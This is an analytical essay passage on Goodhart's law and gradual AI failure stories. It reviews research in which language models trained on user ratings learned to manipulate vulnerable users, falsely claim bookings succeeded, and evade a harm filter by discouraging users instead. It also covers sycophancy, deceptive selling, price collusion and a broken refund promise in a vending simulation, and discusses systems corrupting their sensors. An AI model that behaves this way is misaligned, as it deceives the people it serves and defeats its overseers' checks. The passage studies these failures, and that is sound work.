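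The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of its responses that contained a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. The responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the answer that was supposed to come last. This closely resembles the situation in the omitted-features theorem. The token limit is the budget, length is part of the proxy, and the final answer is an omitted feature that ends up near its minimum.

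The size of the harm depends on how one scores unanswered questions. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and no answer 0, the average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, since the model had little skill to begin with. Sahoo and Shenk also can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. And because they built the proxy to ignore correctness, their result doesn't show how badly a proxy would fail if its designers had tried to make it good.

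### Speed and size

The theorems describe where optimization ends, not how long it takes. Neth acknowledges this and notes that estimating the speed would require assumptions about the path. In the table for his example, V doesn't fall below its starting level until happiness passes 4, and by then the optimizer has already made 80% of its total gain. If it closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the maximum each year, people become worse off than they were at the start during the eighth year. If it closes 1% of the remaining distance each year, this takes about 160 years. Neth gives two reasons to worry more about AI than about earlier uses of proxies: training applies a great deal of optimization, and a single system may operate across the whole planet.

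Actual Balance determines whether the final outcome is worse than today's, but not how much worse. That depends on the floors and on how much people value the omitted features. Some floors are very low, since the floor for public health is presumably that everyone is dead. But the addictive app that maximizes engagement would run out of users long before it reached that floor, so it might stop at a moderate loss.

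The model also gives one optimizer control of every resource. In a real society, a company can take only from what it owns or influences, and a feature it omits may be the main concern of a hospital, a union or a family. The theorem would therefore describe a whole civilization only if nearly all its powerful optimizers omitted the same features. This could happen as it does in Christiano's stories, where every organization turns to goals that are easy to measure and so omits largely the same hard-to-measure features.

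## Influencing the measurement instead of the goal

In the omitted-features model, the optimizer neglects what the proxy leaves out, but the proxy stays accurate, so the service earns the revenue it reports. Part I of *What failure looks like*, by contrast, mostly describes systems that raise the proxy, U, by acting on the people and records that produce it, which makes the effects causal or adversarial. If such effects cause most of the harm, regressional and extremal effects alone can't explain the failure in Part I.

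### Causal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" to mean anyone who uses a proxy to steer a system. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, but causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene in a way that breaks the link between the proxy, U, and the true value, V. *Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for the causal effect by checking whether it disappears when the regulator merely samples a world with a high U instead of bringing one about. For example, searching for districts with few complaints about crime will mostly turn up safe ones, but abolishing the complaint form reduces complaints without making a district safer.

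Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where the regulator can intervene:

- On the metric itself, as when a clerk deletes complaints.
- On an intermediary, something that carries the effect of V to U. Actual safety affects what citizens hear about crime, which affects how safe they say they feel. If the police keep burglaries out of the news, citizens will feel safe at any burglary rate.
- On a shared cause of U and V. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils do better on two different tests, but a score on one probably becomes a poorer guide to the other.

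The regulator need not misunderstand anything. For example, a company that builds windmills where the wind is strongest may know that a large number of them will slow the wind.

A learned proxy can acquire the same weakness from its training data. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and optimizing for its score produces longer answers that are no better. They consider causal Goodhart a generalization of regressional Goodhart and would expect the two to look similar in their experiments. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi also conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning without regard to causal structure can make the proxy diverge from the goal.

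None of this has to lower V, since deleting complaints doesn't cause burglaries. Premise 2 requires people to end up worse off than before, so the intervention must do harm in some other way. Coercion hurts people directly. Manipulation also uses effort that could have gone into the real task. Suppose an hour of patrolling prevents one complaint by preventing a crime, while an hour spent discouraging victims prevents three. A force that has 1,000 hours a week and wants as few complaints as possible will stop patrolling altogether. If it used to patrol, citizens are now less safe than they were. Manipulation raises U with less effort than patrolling does, but the damage comes from the two competing for a limited budget, as in the omitted-features theorem.

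### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In other cases, the agent already wants something different and exploits a selection process it knows is coming.

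Their model of the latter again begins with U = V + X, but the agent makes the error, X, large in the options that serve its own goal. Suppose gambling firms sponsor half the clips on the hypothetical video service, and that people's enjoyment of a clip, apart from the sponsorship, is normally distributed. Clip makers add a cliffhanger to sponsored clips only, which raises those clips' scores by two standard deviations. Sponsored clips will make up about 99.9% of the top 1%. The clip makers did this without touching the service's records, and only had to know which clips it would promote.

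*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is very broad, and that it is defined by the presence of agents while the others are defined by statistics. The post suggests dividing it further, with one subdivision for agents who have so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the person in charge is easier than achieving the goal. It mentions a possibly similar case at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, where bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the accounts. The objection matters here because the same event can be causal or adversarial depending on whether we describe the company and its AI system as one optimizer or as an agent working against the public.

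### The harms in Part I

The table takes society as the regulator, which relies on profit, complaints and reported satisfaction as signs that things are going well.

| Harm in Christiano's story | What changes | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Companies manipulate consumers | The judgement that made sales a sign of benefit | Causal, through an intermediary |
| Companies capture regulators | The rules that blocked harmful ways to make money | Adversarial |
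| Companies extort and steal | Nothing in the measurement, since the profit is real | Extremal |
| Advisers mislead investors about their impact | The investors' beliefs | Causal, through an intermediary |
| Police suppress complaints | The number of complaints | Causal, on the metric itself |
| Police hide their failures | What citizens know about crime | Causal, through an intermediary |
| Legislation hides problems from constituents | What voters can perceive | Causal, through an intermediary |

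Several of the causal entries are also cobra effects if the company or police force has its own aims, because society set the incentive. Only extortion and theft do not influence the measurement. Profit is a fair sign of value when companies earn it through voluntary trade, but companies that search hard enough for profit find other sources.

A defender of the simpler account could say that all seven are extremal at a higher level. Engineers who compare 1,000 recommenders and keep the one with the highest score are only selecting. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that choosing an algorithm by its test results can't produce causal Goodhart, because the choice doesn't affect how the algorithm performs. To the engineers, a winner that misleads its viewers is just an option with a high U and a low V. This description is correct, but it doesn't explain why such options exist, which the theorems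 about selection assume. In most of Christiano's examples, they exist because a system can influence whoever does the measuring.

### Selection, learning and planning

"Manipulation" suggests a manipulator with a purpose, but three quite different processes can produce it.

The simplest way this can happen is through blind selection. Suppose the video service generates thumbnails at random and keeps the ones that lead most people to finish the clip. Some of those thumbnails will promise a revelation that comes only in the last second, or never. The system doesn't represent viewers' beliefs, and all the thumbnails are of a familiar kind, so this requires neither a goal nor a novel situation.

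A system can also learn that misleading people raises its score. It might show misleading thumbnails to viewers who have fallen for them before and honest ones to everybody else. This takes more skill than varying thumbnails at random, because the system has to respond to cues about when the trick works. But that skill can still be a set of habits that apply only in the conditions where training rewarded them, and it doesn't require an internally represented goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense.

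A system that plans to mislead does have such a goal. It predicts what people will believe after each possible action and chooses accordingly. Planning doesn't by definition require novelty, because a system could plan the same deception every day and be rewarded each time. But planning would allow a system to find a deception that training had never rewarded and carry it out competently the first time. Supporters of the interpolation view doubt that a system could do this.

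Commentators disagree about which process Part I describes. The comment *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow” or “non-agentic”* argues that the systems in both parts are optimizers whose learned objectives generalize in the wrong way, and that those in Part I have learned to aim for high scores or for whatever human judges would rate highly. The summary of the debate that it appears under describes the Part I systems as "just trying to do their jobs very well" and reserves adversarial action for Part II. Christiano treated the disagreement as partly about wording. In his replies to *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, he said that if "agentic" covers all machinery that steers the future, he was evidently talking about agents.

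Premise 5 says that no step needs out-of-distribution goal pursuit. If the comment is right about what the systems are, this premise is false for Part I as Christiano intended it. A version that relies on blind selection and learned habits could still satisfy it, if ordinary training can produce serious manipulation in this way.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with chatbots. Companies have good reason to train on user ratings, which cost nothing and reflect customer satisfaction. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model of about 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated its responses. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made responses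 like the best-rated ones more likely and responses like the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated model.

There were four kinds of conversation, each only one or two exchanges long:

- In therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the model highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip.
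- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings afterwards if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the method explores only by random variation and the original model had behaved well in almost all cases. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

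Only some of these conversations involve deception. In the booking case, the model changes a belief that links the real outcome to the rating, which is causal Goodhart through an intermediary. In the therapy case, users get what they asked for and rate it accordingly, but their immediate approval is a poor proxy for their welfare.

### A vulnerable minority

Most people seeking help probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. They call a user gameable if harmful methods can get that user to give positive feedback. The simulated gameable users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and continued to behave properly with the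 rest. It did so even when the gameable users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

Some invented figures show why such a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. A model that encourages everyone lowers its average rating by 0.96, while one that encourages only the gameable 2% raises it by 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart can therefore manipulate the minority without behaving worse towards the majority. The majority's honest ratings protect the minority less as the model gets better at understanding its users.

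Training left the model's behavior toward the gameable users clearly worse than at the start, which is an example of premise 2 on a very small scale. It is less clear that users as a whole were worse off. If the other 98% each gained one unit of value from a more helpful chatbot, total value would fall only if the gameable users lost more than 49 units each.

The experiment is good evidence that manipulation needs no novel situation. The model misbehaved in the same kinds of conversation it had trained on, and training rewarded this. The harmful habits also spread from one topic to another, and often between kinds of conversation, but the main result doesn't depend on that.

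It is harder to tell whether the model had learned a habit or a plan. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes proposed deceiving the user for their own good. It rarely stated a harmful motive. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning) and compare it to how people construct reasons for what they already want to do. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Gao and colleagues had ruled out adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because they thought their models weren't capable enough. Two years later, a model not much larger than theirs could pick out vulnerable users, but nothing shows that it needed a plan to do so.

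These results all come from simulated users, in settings the researchers chose because they expected trouble there. Rewarding a chatbot for encouraging real people to take drugs would be hard to justify ethically. The researchers concede that the advice conversations are unrealistic. As supporting evidence, they cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were in one respect harder to exploit than ordinary users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer.

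### Remedies that moved the problem

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed much of the obviously harmful material, but the model being trained still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

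The booking conversations are the most relevant to Christiano's stories. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A customer with no ticket would have discovered the lie eventually, but one who decides to stay home may never learn that the booking failed. The repairs in the 2021 story fail in much the same way. The model didn't have to understand the judge for this to happen, because the judge removed one highly rated behavior from the training data and the ratings then favored another.

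### Whether manipulation needs an adversary

Critics can reasonably conclude that the claim is false in its narrow form. If most of the harm in Part I comes from influence over the measurement, then regressional and extremal effects alone do not produce that harm. A society would avoid most of the harms in the table, however hard its companies pursued profit, if no company or police force could alter its records or mislead its citizens.

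Premise 5 is a different claim, and it may still be true. The experiment with simulated users shows that ordinary training can reward manipulation in familiar conditions. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse uses policing to model how monitoring by numbers can lead even officials who want to serve the public to concentrate on work that is not in the public interest. So the word "adversarial" isn't enough reason to think the stories assume a hostile machine.

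But blind selection needs many trials with quick results, which limits it more for some of the harms than for others. A company can try 10,000 thumbnails in a day, but it may deal with only a handful of regulators in a decade, and each attempt to influence one takes years. Williams and colleagues had some difficulty even with short delays. When they tried to optimize over as many as ten steps of conversation, training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two. They attribute this to their method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

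Long campaigns to capture a regulator therefore probably need a planner. The planner can be human, since companies employed lobbyists long before they had language models. An AI system that drafts each letter and briefing for a human planner is doing familiar work. In that case, Premise 5 holds, but much of the blame lies with the people who direct the campaign. If the AI system does the planning, the earlier doubt about generalizing from short tasks to long ones applies again.

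Corrupting the sensors themselves would be even harder to reach by small steps. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman asked why an AI system rewarded for videos that people approve of wouldn't simply reprogram the camera. Christiano answered that most plausible routes to corrupted sensors pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI system could recognize and penalize. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. The booking experiment suggests that it could fail sooner for subtle influence, because the judge recognized lies but missed the discouragement. Selection still requires each step to earn a reward, so clumsy attempts to tamper with a camera would have to go unpunished many times before a skilled one appeared. A system that plans could skip those attempts, which is why the seizure of the world's sensors at the end of the 2021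 story is hard to explain without planning.

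## Engagement, satisfaction and profit in deployed systems

Experiments with simulated users can't measure how much a proxy harms real ones. But social media companies have ranked posts by engagement for years, and AI companies have trained chatbots partly on their customers' ratings. We can therefore test two of the premises on real people: that the proxy omits things that matter (premise 1), and that optimizing it in familiar conditions leaves people worse off than before (premise 2). The conditions are mostly familiar because these systems learn from a constant supply of recent data about the kind of users they serve. For profit, the third proxy in Christiano's stories, most of the evidence still comes from simulations.

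### Engagement and what users say they want

Engagement is anything users do that shows a post has held their attention, such as clicking, replying, sharing or watching. Platforms have an incentive to maximize it because most of their revenue comes from advertising. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that advertising pays only if people stay and look. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

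*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of this algorithm with 806 American users. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Both lists reflected the same choices about whom to follow, which matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. However, the algorithm had probably influenced some of those choices earlier.

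The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. If anger followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the algorithm's list would be angrier than one from the chronological list about 70% of the time.

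The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. This is good evidence for premise 1 but weak evidence for premise 2, because across all tweets, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 SD.

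What people say they want is also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A service that optimized stated preferences might therefore please its users and still leave them with a poor understanding of people who disagree with them. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

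The audit has other limits. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one by one, when normally they would have scrolled past many of them. It also measured their reactions immediately after reading, and a slight increase in dislike of an opponent after one tweet may fade within hours.

### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In the largest attempt to measure lasting effects, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, altered the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 American election. One experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months.

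According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people with the usual feed spent 73% more time per day on the platform than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed thus cut time on the platform by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts, but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 15.2% more political content. Meta's ranking had evidently been limiting some of the material that critics blame such rankings for spreading. The chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

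A second experiment tested whether echo chambers, in which people hear only from their own side, increase polarization. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. For the treatment group, they lowered the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports a six-week experiment with more than 60,000 users in which removing political advertisements also had no detectable effect on polarization.

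These results count against the claim that engagement ranking quickly makes individuals more hostile or extreme, but Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 SD or more, so smaller effects remain possible. The timing of the experiments may also have hidden an effect. In an interview reported in Stars and Stripes (2023), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, argued that many users had already joined enormous groups before the experiments began, and that these groups would have filled a chronological feed with problematic posts. She added that Meta had by then introduced some of its most aggressive measures to protect the election. If so, the experiments compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that was less harmful than usual.

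Meta could not block publication of the studies. But *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who assessed the collaboration from outside, thought the company had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner still considered the studies rigorous. Iyer also notes that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them had replaced one engagement-ranked feed with another.

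### Switching the algorithm on

Taking a feed algorithm away from people who have used it for years is not the reverse of giving it to people who haven't. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested both changes on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

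Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased an index of engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not change their views significantly, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. An experiment that only removes the algorithm would miss an effect like this, which may explain some of Meta's null results.

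Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, party loyalty or well-being in either direction, so it isn't obvious that anyone was harmed. Whether a conservative shift is a loss depends on one's politics, as it would for a shift to the left. Either way, changing the feed altered people's opinions, and few of them would have chosen the change for that purpose. The main result comes from only about 1,200 people, since three-quarters of participants had started on the algorithmic feed. It also covers X's ranking in only one summer, and that ranking may have reflected more than engagement.

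### Re-ranking feeds

Newer experiments keep the algorithm but use a browser extension to reorder its results, based on whether a language model or another automatic tool classifies posts as hostile or constructive.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran an experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, they altered feeds for a week. One treatment group saw 91% fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes than its control group, and another saw 23% more. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the opposing party became 2.1 degrees warmer in the first group and 2.5 degrees colder in the second. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that changes of this size normally take about three years in the United States.

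The comparison makes the effect, two degrees out of a hundred, sound larger than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect may be close to zero. While reading, people with less hostile feeds reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment showed no emotional difference. The study also doesn't show whether the change in warmth would have lasted, grown or faded over a year.

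*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of that question by testing five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X together, with 9,386 people over six months. Some algorithms moved constructive posts up, one also moved toxic posts down, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the five reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

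An effect this small is compatible with the Meta results, because they could rule out only effects more than four times as large. One drawback was that people reported slightly more negative experiences on social media. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so many participants presumably still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, which would have diluted any effect. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, because authors would then have a reason to write differently, which is plausible but untested.

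Neither experiment found a large change in engagement, the proxy. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant difference in time spent, shares or likes. In the longer study, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So feeds with nearly the same engagement can differ somewhat in how they affect people. Ranking by engagement may also amplify hostility indirectly. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile, so a ranking that simply promoted politics would also promote hostile posts.

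Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders supply their own rankings, so researchers could build the whole feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on the network with 2,000 Americans around the 2024 election. William Brady's team compared a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed modeled on those of large platforms, and a feed that limited the influence of extreme users. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it.

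People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. This matters for the gradual stories because someone who thinks everybody else accepts abuse has less reason to object to it. But the engagement feed did not significantly change people's own posting, liking and sharing. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The percentages may not apply to X or Facebook, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers used their own imitation of an engagement feed.

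All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they can't capture a loop in which the ranking shapes the audience and the audience's reactions then shape the ranking. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme content. Krueger and colleagues produced the same kind of self-caused shift in their toy news recommender. The 2025 experiment had human participants, but it did not take place on a working platform.

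### Ratings and flattery

Chatbots offer a second test, because companies can ask users directly whether they liked an answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic. The updated model told people what they wanted to hear, praising poor ideas, validating doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

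OpenAI reported on May 2 that the update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Testing hadn't revealed the problem. Most automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

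This is the clearest case of a satisfaction proxy going wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it closely resembles what Williams and colleagues saw when they trained chatbots on simulated ratings. It is less controlled than their experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and more recent data, and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also did not count how many people took bad advice in those few days.

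A controlled study provides better evidence about why ratings favor flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments, a total of 1,604 people then considered a conflict with another person and received either flattering or more critical advice from an AI system. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

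People who received flattering advice were less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the system more and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address that person's point of view. The other person in the quarrel never rates the conversation, so a company that trains on ratings leaves out someone with a direct interest in the outcome. That person's interests are almost literally an omitted feature in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

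The study measured intentions after a short exchange, and people who intend to apologize may not do so. Some people in a quarrel are also in the right and shouldn't be persuaded to apologize. But if the flattering system were simply better at identifying those people, it would have had to consider the other side's case more often, and it did so less often.

The best evidence from real conversations is in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs of disempowerment. The paper distinguishes three kinds, in which a user comes to believe something false about the world, adopts value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. An automated classifier separated conversations that risked such an outcome from those in which it seemed to have happened.

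Severe risk of disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and apparent actual disempowerment was rarer still. Both were more common when there were signs such as user vulnerability or heavy dependence on the assistant. The rate of risk was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though that figure must include milder cases. Software development, which made up around 40% of all use, carried very little risk. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, a severe-risk rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 50,000 cases a day.

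Users gave higher ratings to conversations with a greater risk of disempowerment. But ratings fell below average when a user seemed to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgment, which suggests that people sometimes notice and regret it. Users who had apparently come to believe something false kept giving high ratings, as one would expect, since they didn't know the belief was false. Because ratings are a better guide to harms that users notice than to errors they don't, a company that trained on them would correct the noticed harms more readily.

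The study worked from transcripts and did not check what happened in users' lives afterwards. A classifier can also mistake a user who sounds convinced for one who is, and people who rate conversations may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The study did not train a model on the ratings, so it shows that the incentive exists in ordinary use but not how much training on the ratings would change a model's behavior.

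### Profit in simulated markets

Researchers can't easily give an AI system the chance to cheat real customers, so nearly all the direct evidence on profit comes from artificial markets.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models competed for simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters or readers and chose between the texts, and training reinforced the winning ones. The table shows how the competing models changed.

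| Simulated contest | Gain in the proxy | Change in the content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The models became less honest even though their instructions told them to stay truthful, and the instructions evidently had less influence than the rewards of competition. The percentages are relative, so an increase of 188.6% could take disinformation from 2% of posts to about 6%, or from 20% to about 58%. Real customers can return a product, warn their friends and refuse to buy again. The simulated contest ends with the sale and leaves out the feedback that makes honesty profitable, so it probably exaggerates how much deception pays in a long-term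 business. It may be more realistic for one-off purchases, or for elections, where voters have to wait years to punish a lie.

Language models can also raise profit without misleading anyone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let pricing agents based on GPT-4 compete in a simulated market with two sellers. Each agent received past prices and profits and kept notes for itself. No one told the agents to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. Their prices still settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, and more emphasis on long-term profit led to higher ones. The agents' notes suggested that they were pricing to avoid a price war.

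A simple market shows who would lose. Suppose 100 people each want one unit of a product that costs \$20 to make, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from \$0 to \$100. If competition keeps the price at \$20, 80 people buy, and together they gain \$3,200 in value beyond what they pay. If the sellers can charge the monopoly price of \$60, only 40 people buy, and the customers' gain falls to \$800. Of the \$2,400 that customers lose, \$1,600 goes to the sellers as profit and \$800 goes to no one. Society is worse off by \$800, or by more if one considers the transfer to sellers a harm in itself.

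There is some evidence of this from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older and simpler software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations around 2017, when pricing algorithms became widely available. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both had apparently adopted an algorithm, but not when only one had. The stations did not announce adoption, so the researchers inferred it from changes in how stations set their prices. The finding supports the simulations on the direction of the effect, but the effect was not catastrophic, since motorists still bought petrol.

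Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock by email, setting prices and answering complaints. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about \$8,000 on average, compared with about \$5,500 for the previous best model. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers in negotiations and, in a version with several machines, arranged prices with competing models.

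The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so this is partly a case of a model taking an order literally. It was also in a simulation, and may have realized that. The result still shows that a system can manage a small business for profit over many simulated months and find several of the dishonest methods in Christiano's list without further prompting. But no real customer was denied a refund, and a model's behavior under an unrestricted order is poor evidence of how companies will instruct it.

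### Divergence, harm and decline

Premise 2 requires a finding that society ends up worse off than before the optimization started. That is easy to confuse with a finding that the proxy diverges from true value, or that someone is harmed.

The first has solid support for engagement and ratings, from real users and with suitable comparisons, but the divergence is partial. Engagement ranking showed people political tweets they valued less, though they valued the feed as a whole slightly more, and Meta's version filtered out untrustworthy sources better than a chronological list did. In the terms used for reward models, the proxy U still carries a good deal of information about the true value V. For profit, the evidence that AI systems depart from customers' interests comes mainly from simulations whose designers left out many of the constraints that keep real sellers honest.

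There is less evidence of harm. The feed experiments found brief anger, slightly colder feelings and mistaken ideas about what other people tolerate, which most people would hardly notice. Flattering advice probably damages some relationships, and a small share of chatbot conversations seem to leave people with false beliefs, which could be very serious for them. Because these harms fall unevenly, a few people may suffer large losses even if the average effect is near zero. These losses would threaten civilization only if they became common or affected something everyone depends on.

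None of the experiments comes close to establishing the third finding, and more participants wouldn't have helped, because most of the experiments compare one ranking with another, while the status quo baseline is life before engagement ranking. The nearest substitute for that baseline is leaving the platform altogether. Iyer describes a study of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. In a separate analysis of the users' emotional state, Allcott and colleagues found that deactivation improved it by about 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. With an effect of 0.06 SD, a randomly chosen person who left would feel better than one who stayed about 52% of the time. This is some evidence for premise 2, but it covers only mood and measures the effect of the whole platform rather than its ranking.

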